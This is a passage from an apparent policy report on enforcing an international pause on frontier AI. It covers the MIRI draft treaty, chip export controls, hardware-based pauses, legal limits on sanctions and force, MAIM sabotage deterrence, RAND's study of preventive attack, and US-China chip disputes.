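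Members are supposed to try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and the Security Council first, but they may skip these steps in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". Many cases would qualify because, by the formula given earlier, 1,000 H100 chips could reach the 10²⁴ limit in 29 days, which is too short for most sanctions to have any effect.

The draft also assumes that anyone who breaks the limits without permission is aiming at superintelligence. A holdout that trained a medium-sized language model for its own civil service could therefore become a target. Scher and colleagues admit that 10²⁴ is below the level at which they expect danger, but they chose a low figure because nobody can predict which run will produce a dangerous model. The proportionality test should protect such a holdout, but the attacking state would apply the test itself, and the Executive Council would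 review the decision only afterwards.

The procedure is weakest between the United States and China. The Council acts by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and decide alone whether to impose sanctions or attack. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to insist on verifying compliance themselves, and accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. The two countries might refuse any stronger arrangement, but this one adds little to what they could do without a treaty.

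Article XV lets a member withdraw with 12 months' notice. It must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and it can still be attacked later if it tries to build superintelligence. A government that had decided to race would probably keep its chips. It could then finish a very large training run long before the 12 months were over, so the notice would serve mainly to warn everyone else.

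Scher and colleagues mention some stronger safeguards that they left out of the text. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that permanently shut the clusters down, or chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a similar way to disable smuggled chips by withholding the signal that licenses them. Such devices would allow enforcement without bombing, but governments may not want to give a rival they distrust the ability to shut down part of their economies.

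### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

The United States could also put pressure on other countries without a treaty. On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would impose "an immediate federal moratorium on AI data centers" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The moratorium would last until national safeguards ensured that AI was safe, workers shared the gains, and data centres did not raise electricity prices or harm communities and the environment.

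The sponsors say the bill would also stop a global race by barring American companies from exporting "AI computing infrastructure" to any country without its own safeguards for safety, workers and the environment. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law before then.

The export ban would apply to countries without the required laws, even if they had paused AI development. Few governments could show that they guarantee safe AI, protect workers from it and prevent environmental harm, so the ban would initially cover most American allies. It would affect China less, because China already cannot buy the best American chips. Supporters could argue that allies are the most likely to pass similar laws to keep their supplies. But a government could do this while its companies kept training larger models, because the stated conditions don't require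 a cap on AI development.

The ban could still slow AI everywhere by shrinking the market for chips. American companies would have no new data centres to put them in, and Nvidia could export to few countries. Foreign chip designers might supply the rest unless the United States also restricted foreign chips made with American technology. American developers could go on training models in existing data centres, so the bill is closer to a cap on growth than a halt to AI development.

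### Trading throttling for a slowdown

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that Beijing will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States must therefore be prepared to threaten throttling to bring about a mutual deal. The subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests that Washington would give up the throttling if China agreed to slow down.

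Amodei's September essay made a less attractive offer, because China would have had to slow down and would still have faced export controls.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing with full access to foreign chips is worth 5 to China, racing under a tight embargo is worth 2, and a mutual slowdown without an embargo is worth 3. China prefers to race, but if the United States credibly threatens an embargo, China does better to accept the slowdown. If the embargo would continue even after China agreed, the slowdown might be worth only 1, and China should refuse. The threat works only if China believes that the United States will impose the embargo if China refuses and won't if it agrees.

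Beijing has reasons to doubt both American threats of economic pressure and American promises to lift restrictions. GZERO Media notes that Trump backed down from his trade war in 2025 after China retaliated effectively. A president would also find it difficult to guarantee that Congress and later presidents would not reimpose restrictions, particularly because many American politicians support chip controls for reasons unrelated to a pause.

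Tariffs are an alternative, but the president now has less freedom to impose them. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law. A few months later, the Atlantic Council's *As the Trump-Xi summit draws closer, trade uncertainty still looms large* put the average tariff on Chinese goods at about 24%, counting only duties under older trade laws. Extending one set of these duties to 80% of Chinese imports would raise the average to only about 28%. Doubling the main rate in that set from 25% to 50% would restore the previous level of pressure, but China would almost certainly retaliate, perhaps by restricting rare earths again.

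Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions whether chips alone give Washington enough leverage, because China will find its way around any single control. It recommends combining limits on compute with restrictions on who can use advanced models and checks on cloud customers, all with allies' backing. This would make the threat more serious but complicate the bargain, because Washington would need its allies' help to impose the restrictions and their consent to lift them.

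Even a credible offer might fail if China expects to overtake the United States. The Brussels Times opinion article *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that Chinese developers are closing the gap with the United States and that China is adding power stations much faster, so a slowdown now would hold China back just as its advantages began to matter. On this view, the American threat is strongest today and will weaken as Chinese chips improve, which favours an early deal but also gives Beijing a reason to wait.

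### The hardwired pause

A group of researchers has proposed a pause that relies on chip design rather than on threats. Three of its members, professors at the University of California, Berkeley, summarise the plan in an article that Mint republished. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips for inference (running a model that is already trained). Some would have the structure and weights (the learned numbers) of one approved model built into their circuits, so they could run that model quickly but could not practically train a new one. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones came into service. The professors think such a pause could last a decade or more.

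Governments would control the sale of training chips, advanced lithography machines and rare earths. The lithography machines are hard to smuggle, because shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and their mirrors come from a single German company, Zeiss. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also considers a halt in chip production feasible, because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. But such a ban would need China's cooperation, because China refines most rare earths and makes some of its own AI chips.

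Article VII of the MIRI draft would allow inspectors to restrict the speed of connections between chips, because training currently needs much faster connections than inference. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. These models are small, but they suggest that slow connections may not prevent training for long. A chip with one model built into it avoids this problem, but its owner might have to replace the chip to correct a dangerous flaw in the model.

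Stopping chip production would also preserve the time other states have to react to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause by the United States and China and concludes that it holds only while each side has time to answer a secret advance. If the number of chips keeps growing, this time shrinks even when everyone complies. Suppose a state needs 12 months to overtake the frozen frontier with the chips it could secretly divert. If the number it can divert doubles every year, it will need six months after one year and three months after two. The MIRI draft would let the Executive Council cap chip production for this reason, but would still allow some expansion.

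Existing chips are the main weakness of the hardwired pause. The professors estimate that an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to develop models far beyond current ones. Large AI companies already have that many, so the pause would be vulnerable until these chips were gone. The professors accept that states might not sustain the pause without a thorough census of existing chips. They also warn that the companies whose models were built into the new chips could become privileged monopolists.

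They expect the agreement to last because states would weigh the immediate gains from cheating against the loss of all future cooperation. As in the longer RAND game, this requires good monitoring and patient leaders, but they doubt that American and Chinese leaders are patient enough. Their article does not propose sanctions or force against a state that keeps making training chips, so it doesn't address what would happen if China did.

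### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests

Much of the MIRI draft follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, withdrew and tested a weapon in 2006. The Security Council responded with sanctions, but North Korea kept its programme. The world has so far survived these four failures. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so an AI treaty that worked only as well as the NPT would fail by their standard.

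They reply that more states would probably have nuclear weapons without the NPT. They cite the precedents only to show that such measures are politically possible, and base their case for effectiveness on the chip industry. This distinction is reasonable, because uranium is found in many countries, while almost all advanced AI chips come from a few factories that depend on a single supplier of lithography machines. The NPT also allows five states to keep nuclear weapons, whereas the MIRI draft would ban superintelligence for everyone, including the two countries that run the coalition.

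But the nuclear record is encouraging mainly about restraining weaker states. The great powers have used the NPT to put pressure on countries such as Iran and North Korea, but have never had to make one another give up nuclear weapons. A pause would have to restrain the United States and China. Enforcement would also have to come early, because a state that completed a superintelligence it could control might be as difficult to punish as a state with nuclear weapons. This is one reason the MIRI draft allows force on evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence.

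### Attracting researchers and chips

A pause makes staying outside it more valuable. If everyone else stops, a holdout can hire researchers who want to continue and host companies that want to build data centres. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists this movement of researchers among the ways restrictions could fail. Barnett also co-wrote the MIRI draft.

The draft relies partly on the small number of AI experts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them, keep track of their jobs, punish forbidden research and pay them to do other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, similarly tried to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. But the small number also helps a holdout, which would need to attract only a few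 AI experts. Democracies would find it hard to stop experts who had broken no law from emigrating.

Withholding chips is probably the better response, because frontier researchers can do much less without them. Members of the MIRI coalition would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval. That rule would not stop companies from moving chips to a likely holdout before the treaty took effect. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might also stockpile compute. Longer negotiations increase the danger, and MIRI's plan for a staged agreement puts two rounds of declarations and information sharing before any limits on training. Tracking chips during those early rounds, as Scher and colleagues recommend, would at least show where the chips went.

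### Why enforcement becomes harder with time

Algorithmic progress is a bigger long-term problem than stockpiles. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how soon a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fall below the thresholds in the MIRI draft if progress continued at a constant rate.

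| Annual fall in compute needed | Below the ban at 10²⁴ | Below the monitoring threshold at 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Even if a holdout built nothing dangerous itself, its researchers could weaken a pause by publishing more efficient algorithms, which would let people everywhere train stronger models below the compute thresholds. The coalition could respond by lowering the thresholds, but it would then have to find and inspect ever smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 10,000 H100s are fairly easy to find, but that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

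Once someone has trained a dangerous model, it can run on only a few chips, even though training it may take 10,000 to 100,000. The weights of the leading open models fit in about one terabyte, so a state could not prove to others that it had deleted every copy. Sanctions or air strikes might shut down a data centre but miss a copy stored elsewhere.

Barnett rates weak deterrence and a refusal to accept inspections as reversible, because governments can change their minds, but he rates algorithmic progress and the release of dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse. He concludes that governments should act early to keep restraint possible, even if they do not want a pause yet. Tracking chips and keeping production concentrated would be a relatively small burden compared with attacking data centres later.

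The timing is much less certain than the direction. Estimates range from 3 to 60, so a government cannot use them to determine whether it has one year or several. Past progress also came from an industry with huge resources, so a research ban and a shortage of chips for experiments should slow further progress. Believing that their last chance to act is approaching can also make leaders too eager to use force, because they have less reason to wait for better evidence.

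### Legal limits on sanctions and force

International law leaves states fairly free to withhold trade. Refusing to sell chips or issue visas is unfriendly but legal, unless the state has promised otherwise. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo on Nicaragua as a breach of the general rule against intervention, although it found that the embargo violated a treaty between the two countries. Members of the World Trade Organization have promised not to ban most exports to one another, with an exception for essential security interests. A chip embargo against a suspected superintelligence project would fit this exception better than the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez ban, which also depends on whether other countries protect workers and the environment.

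Under the law of countermeasures, if one state breaks an obligation to another, the injured state may suspend some of its own obligations to the offender to make it comply. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001. The response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, and it may not use force. Members of a pause could take countermeasures against a member that cheated, but not against a state that never joined, because that state would break no obligation by continuing AI development.

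Force is much harder to justify. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against other states, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI draft cites Article 51 and argues that the speed and scale of the threat may require "pre-emptive" action. Many governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but training an AI model is not an armed attack, and its developer may not intend one. Most of the strikes the draft allows would be preventive. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

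Supporters could argue that the law should adapt to a danger it was not written for, and that no state can wait for a superintelligence to attack first. But a few states cannot change the law by signing a treaty, because Article 103 of the UN Charter makes Charter obligations override those in other agreements, and a treaty does not bind countries that have not joined it. Treaty members might consent in advance to strikes on their own territory, but lawyers disagree about whether that consent would still count if the government objected at the time.

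The legality of cyber sabotage is less clear. An operation that physically destroyed a data centre would probably count as a use of force. One that temporarily disrupted a training run might be a lawful countermeasure against a treaty member that had cheated, but it could violate the sovereignty of a country that had refused to join.

The Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force if it finds a threat to peace, even against a state that has not signed a treaty. This takes nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. If the United States and China both wanted to stop a small holdout, they might get a resolution, as they did against North Korea in 2006, but if China or Russia were the holdout, it would veto the resolution. Other countries would then have no legal duty to impose sanctions, and any attack would be much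 harder to defend as lawful.

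## Strategy papers on sabotage and preventive attack

A government that feared a foreign AI project could try to sabotage it without going to war. The best-known account of this is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. They predicted a regime of mutual sabotage, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. MAIM does not require anyone to pause, but states that had paused would face the same question of whether they could stop a holdout by threatening its data centres.

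### The case for MAIM

Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the argument and answered its critics. They think a state with sole control of a superintelligence could invent new weapons so quickly that even its rivals' nuclear forces might no longer deter it. Russia, for example, would not believe an American promise to use such power peacefully. The same commitment problem gives rivals a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. Even the developer's allies might sympathise, because a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten them too.

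Hendrycks and Khoja also think rivals can stop such a project. Frontier AI takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could delay supplies of the best chips by months or years.

The possible measures form an escalation ladder. States would begin with espionage to learn what a rival was building. Covert sabotage would come next, followed by cyberattacks that the victim could not miss. If these failed, states might use conventional weapons against data centres, and the step after that is a wider conflict. The early steps are meant to make the later ones unnecessary by showing the developer how seriously its rivals take the project.

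The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is the most plausible way for a small lead to become an overwhelming one, and also a plausible way to lose control of the resulting systems.

Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens revenge after an attack, MAIM works by disabling a project in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In this report's terms, it would usually be preventive. They also argue that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. The UN Charter offers little support for this, but they expect norms to change as governments understand the danger.

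The 2025 paper presented MAIM as a description of how AI powers already relate to one another and as something governments should strengthen. Delaney separates these two claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He is a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, but writes in his own name. Hendrycks and Khoja defend the description by noting that spies and cyber commands need little reason to study a rival's technology and prepare attacks on it. That makes espionage against AI companies very likely. But they cite no case of a state sabotaging a rival's frontier AI project, so the upper part of the ladder remains a forecast.

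### Whether rivals would see a dangerous project in time

MAIM depends on each state knowing how far its rivals have progressed. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that a state might miss a real breakthrough or mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one. For instance, China could stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and American officials could take this for a rush to build superintelligence and order sabotage.

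Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but counting them shows little about improvements in algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because the company had needed much less money and infrastructure than American developers. The work is also spread over many sites, with at least a dozen companies building frontier models in the United States alone. Arnold expects states to also use secrecy and false information to confuse their rivals, since a project that looks backward is less likely to attract sabotage. Each side may also strike first because it thinks the other is about to.

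Delaney is more confident that China would notice an American project, because American companies protect their secrets poorly. He thinks the Chinese government could still be surprised, because many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, and because even perfect spying would not reveal what an unprecedented technology will do.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage at least gives states a reason to accept inspections. They are right that the problem exists without MAIM, but a sabotage policy can make it worse. Preparations for an attack may alarm a rival that detects them, and developers who expect sabotage have more reason to hide their work.

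### How clear the red lines need to be

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney draw several contrasts with nuclear deterrence, including unclear red lines and the difficulty of working out who carried out an attack. Red lines are unclear because an AI programme grows gradually, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Delaney adds in a later article that the United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs so gradually that no single step gave China an occasion to act.

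Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence recursion is a usable threshold. David Abecassis, one of the people behind the MIRI draft agreement, objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years according to most projections, and that if those projections are wrong, states can agree on an earlier threshold and enforce it with inspections.

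They also argue that a red line does not have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Delaney similarly notes that NATO has not specified exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a member shoots it down, yet Russia is more cautious than it would be if it expected no response.

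These examples support ambiguity only up to a point. Anyone who attacks a power grid or flies a fighter into foreign airspace knows the other side will see it as hostile, but a company that hands another part of its research to AI may not think it is threatening anyone, and its government may not know about it. Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day ban on using a new model to train its successor would set a clearer line close to the same danger, though compliance would be hard to check from abroad.

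### Projects that can survive sabotage

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a more basic doubt in a RAND commentary on MAIM about whether the threat of sabotage would deter a state. The state would lose its AI programme whether it gave in to the threat or was sabotaged, so it seems to lose nothing by carrying on.

Whether they are right depends on what sabotage costs beyond the programme itself. Suppose that stopping is worth 0 to a state and success is worth V, that sabotage works with probability q, and that it then does additional damage D. The state should race if

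(1 − q)V > qD

If V is 10 and sabotage works 90% of the time, stopping is the better choice once the additional damage, D, exceeds about 1.1. If sabotage works only half the time, D has to exceed 10. D includes any further spending that sabotage would waste and the risk of more attacks. The objection is therefore weaker the more reliable sabotage is, so it matters whether a developer can protect itself.

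Delaney thinks the United States might continue AI development in underground data centres or by spreading its training over many sites. Start-ups have trained small models across continents, which suggests that distributed training is possible, though nobody has yet shown it for frontier models. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that such protection takes time and money away from research, so the threat of attack slows a project even if no attack follows. A state that protected its project this way while refusing inspections and ignoring earlier warnings would also confirm its rivals' fears. Delaney adds that an attacker could do lasting harm by tampering with a model, or merely claiming to have done so, because the victim might no longer trust the model for military work.

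### Whether sabotage would lead to a wider war

The strongest reason for a state not to sabotage its rival is fear of escalation. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars, and an attack on American soil would break that pattern. According to Delaney, AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that the victim might see a limited attack as the start of a larger one. The risk is greater for China because it would have to strike from a long distance. Its long-range missiles apparently cannot deliver a strike that Washington would recognise as non-nuclear, so even a conventional attack could look like the start of a nuclear war.

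To reduce these risks, MAIM's supporters recommend that states discuss their red lines, make the escalation ladder known, and build data centres far from towns so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They also accept that some states might skip the ladder. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

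Their defence works if the alternative is an unrestrained race, but it is less convincing if states could restrain themselves without threatening one another. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, considers four futures, including a "threat of sabotage" scenario in which AI development stays slow because countries threaten each other's projects. Barnett and Scher prefer an agreed halt. Sabotage might remain an implicit threat under such a halt, but governments could act on inspectors' findings rather than on guesses.

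### One estimate of the odds

Delaney breaks the claim that MAIM will happen into three premises and estimates the probability of each. He assumes the United States leads and China is the saboteur, although he thinks the argument would also work with the roles reversed.

1. China expects to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
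3. If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The same figures also imply how likely the argument is to fail at each point:

| Outcome | Implied probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |
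| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

The third row is the most worrying. If China seriously sabotaged American AI, these figures give a 40% chance that the United States would retaliate, carry on regardless, or both. Delaney does not derive the numbers from data, and the premises affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

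He expects the United States to give way, partly because it could do so through a joint slowdown close to a pause. A China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI development, which would make such a slowdown easier to negotiate. American leaders who did not want to look weak could say they had slowed down because of their own safety concerns. Outsiders could therefore find it hard to tell whether an announced pause was a response to coercion.

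### RAND's study of preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask when leaders would go to war rather than let the balance of power change. RAND published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They identify the conditions that encourage preventive wars and apply them to three scenarios involving AGI. They assume rapid progress and examine its political effects, so the study provides no evidence on whether AGI is near.

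Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables in the RAND report:

- how the balance of power is expected to shift
- how well the available preventive measures would work
- how much those measures would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including the possibility that it will make extreme demands once it is stronger.

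An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and think these changes will come quickly and give the first country to build it a lasting lead. If AGI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack. Leaders would also have to believe that force could stop the shift in power without starting a general war that ended just as badly for them.

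Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. In the usual picture of MAIM, by contrast, the state that is behind sabotages the leader. One plausible reason for their finding is that a state with AGI would have seen what the technology can do and might have better weapons for the attack, while a state without it would be attacking a stronger opponent based on a forecast.

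The finding is compatible with Delaney's much higher figures, because cyberattacks and covert sabotage alone can satisfy his second premise. States may be fairly likely to interfere with each other's AI projects but unlikely to fight a war over them.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of other RAND research, notes that uncertainty about what AGI will do might strengthen the pressure to act, but might also deter leaders from taking large risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

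Clark concludes from the study that leaders who believe AI may transform the world are more likely to consider an attack, so telling them this can raise the risk even though it seems responsible. Campaigners for a pause face the same problem, because governments are unlikely to stop unless they are convinced that the stakes are enormous. It probably matters which danger the campaigners emphasise. Warning that superintelligence will make its owner all-powerful gives every state a reason to race and a reason to attack, while warning that nobody could control it also gives the developer a reason to stop.

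The RAND report recommends making attacks harder by spreading data centres out, fortifying them and building spare capacity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient without trying to win the race or restrict its pace. MAIM's supporters instead want AI projects to remain visible and vulnerable. Their approach would make a pause easier to inspect, because chips are easier to count in a few large sites than in many protected ones. But it would also leave every member of the pause exposed to an attack based on a mistake.

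### A holdout that races ahead

In a pause, the states that had stopped would be the most tempted to attack, because each month the holdout kept advancing would increase the shift in power they expected. The other variables in the RAND study depend on who the holdout is. A small country without nuclear weapons, whose chips were in one or two places, would be relatively easy to attack and slow to recover. If the holdout were the United States or China, an attack would be far more dangerous and the target could rebuild faster. Sabotage is therefore least attractive against the holdouts most capable of reaching superintelligence.

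A pausing state has one advantage over the saboteur described in most accounts of MAIM. Delaney expects that a country would provoke escalation if it sabotaged its rival while racing ahead itself. A country that had already stopped could more credibly claim that it wanted to prevent superintelligence rather than own it, and could offer the holdout the same limits it had accepted.

Starting with espionage and minor disruption gives the holdout time to negotiate, but also time to finish its work or protect its data centres. Governments that expected only one chance at an effective attack might skip these milder measures.

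### A member suspected of secret work

Mistakes are likely here because cheating may be rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of members run a forbidden project in a given year. Intelligence services detect 80% of these projects but also raise a false alarm about 10% of innocent members. In 1,000 such cases, there would be 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of alarms would be correct. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1%, about 81% would be correct.

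A government that attacked on the first kind of alarm would usually hit an innocent member. This is a reason to demand inspection before any sabotage, as in the MIRI draft, whose Article XII makes force a last resort except in emergencies. Members also need to respond quickly, because a long argument over access looks the same as stalling.

Protective measures could cause misunderstandings too. A member might bury a data centre because it feared thieves or terrorists, and its partners might conclude that it was preparing to cheat. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM could ask companies not to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing. During a pause this would be a risky substitute for inspections, because weak security would also let thieves steal the most capable existing models. A rival that gained access to check for violations could also copy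 the research it found, a danger Arnold warns of with espionage under MAIM.

### A leader that pauses openly

A leading state that credibly pauses gives its rivals a chance to catch up and removes their main reason to attack it. Delaney thinks China would see no need for sabotage if it expected to follow closely behind, and an American pause would make that expectation more realistic.

The timing of the pause may matter a great deal. If the leading country stopped before anyone had AGI, it would have no monopoly to defend. If it stopped after developing AGI, it would see a rival gradually catching up and be tempted to use its advantage while it lasted, which is the situation Burdette and Demelash consider most likely to produce an attack.

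Rivals would also worry that the leader might resume development, since it would still have its chips, researchers and models. They would have to treat the leader as a possible cheat even without an agreement. A promise not to resume would reassure them only if they believed it, and they would want to know what the leader intended to do with its power if it did resume.

### Reassuring rivals

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could make such assurances believable. Patell works at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, and Guest at IAPS. They use "restraint" to mean deciding not to threaten another country's survival, even if American AI made it easy to do so. They treat refraining from developing superintelligence as a separate strategy, but a government that paused could pursue both. They note that Hendrycks and Khoja assume states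 cannot trust one another with superintelligence, without considering whether a state could deliberately build that trust.

They do not think the United States could fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States was about to become dominant and wanted to destroy its enemies. But real rivals are likely to be less certain, which makes reassurance easier. Suppose, as an invented example, that Beijing sees a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then destroy the Chinese state. The combined risk is 12.5%. If Beijing would attack only above 10%, Washington needs to bring the last figure below 40%. If Beijing were sure of the first two, Washington would have to bring the last figure below 10%.

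Patell and Guest start with costly signals, which are believable because a state with bad intentions would be reluctant to pay for them. There are four kinds:

- Tying hands means accepting a cost that falls due only if the state breaks its word, such as damage to its reputation.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start and never recovered.
- Instalment costs continue into the future whatever the state does.
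- Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the state can recover some of them later.

Two problems make all of these weaker in the case of AI. Patell and Guest call one the power shift problem. A loss that seems large today might be trivial to a country whose economy and armed forces had been transformed by AI, so an aggressive government could accept the loss, wait until it was dominant, and then break its promise. The other problem is that American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to.

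The other, the type shift problem, is that a state's intentions can change. A president who sincerely promised restraint could be replaced by one who was not committed to it, or might have a change of mind at the prospect of overwhelming power. Patell and Guest therefore also look for what they call foreclosure guarantees, actions that would make an attack on a rival's survival very difficult or impossible even for a government that wanted one.

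The proposed options include diplomacy, rules about sovereignty in the written specifications for how AI models should behave, hardware that prevents AI from having certain capabilities, and changes to how the government authorises secret programmes and the use of military force. Other, more speculative mechanisms rely on technology that nobody has yet built.

Rivals could check some of these measures much more easily than others. China can read a public promise or a new American law on war powers, but neither proves that a president would obey it in a crisis. Delaney suggests a specification that forbids an AI to help overthrow foreign governments and requires it to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. A company could publish the specification, but China would need access to the training process to confirm that the model followed it, and could not easily rule out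 a second model without the restriction. Changes to secret programmes are the hardest to verify, because the government would have to reveal part of what it wants to protect. Limits built into hardware are more promising if inspectors can examine the chips, although inspections would not cover chips at undeclared sites.

Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If that view is still common, Beijing would probably give little weight to a company pause that the US government had not endorsed.

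A government's pause would be a costly signal, and an unusually visible one if it covered large data centres. The pausing state would lose progress every month, as with an instalment cost, and would find it difficult to recover the lost time. It would also be sending the signal before the shift in power that makes later promises hard to believe. But the next government could end the pause, so rivals would still have reason to ask for inspections and some obstacle to a rapid restart.

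## Chip controls and retaliation between the United States and China

Since 2022 the United States has tried to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers, and China has responded mainly by restricting mineral exports. This dispute is the closest example of how one great power might slow another's AI development by economic means. However, the United States gives national security as its reason for the controls, and according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, it bans sales of its most advanced chips to China to keep an edge in AI. It is not enforcing a pause, and it has not offered to lift the controls if China stops developing AI.

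### From the first chip controls to the Busan truce

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad export restrictions on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). In 2023 the United States also tried to stop Chinese AI companies from ordering the chips through foreign affiliates. Many of these companies then rented computing power from data centres abroad, especially in South-East Asia, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. The controls applied to shipments of chips, and renting brought none into China.

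China's first countermeasures were export restrictions on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optical equipment. The restrictions began in August 2023, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). In December 2024 the Biden administration extended its controls on chip technology, and that month China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium but only 36% of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), so American buyers had far more alternatives for antimony than for gallium. Evertiq also reported that the ban caused shortages in the United States and that some companies got around it by shipping through third countries.

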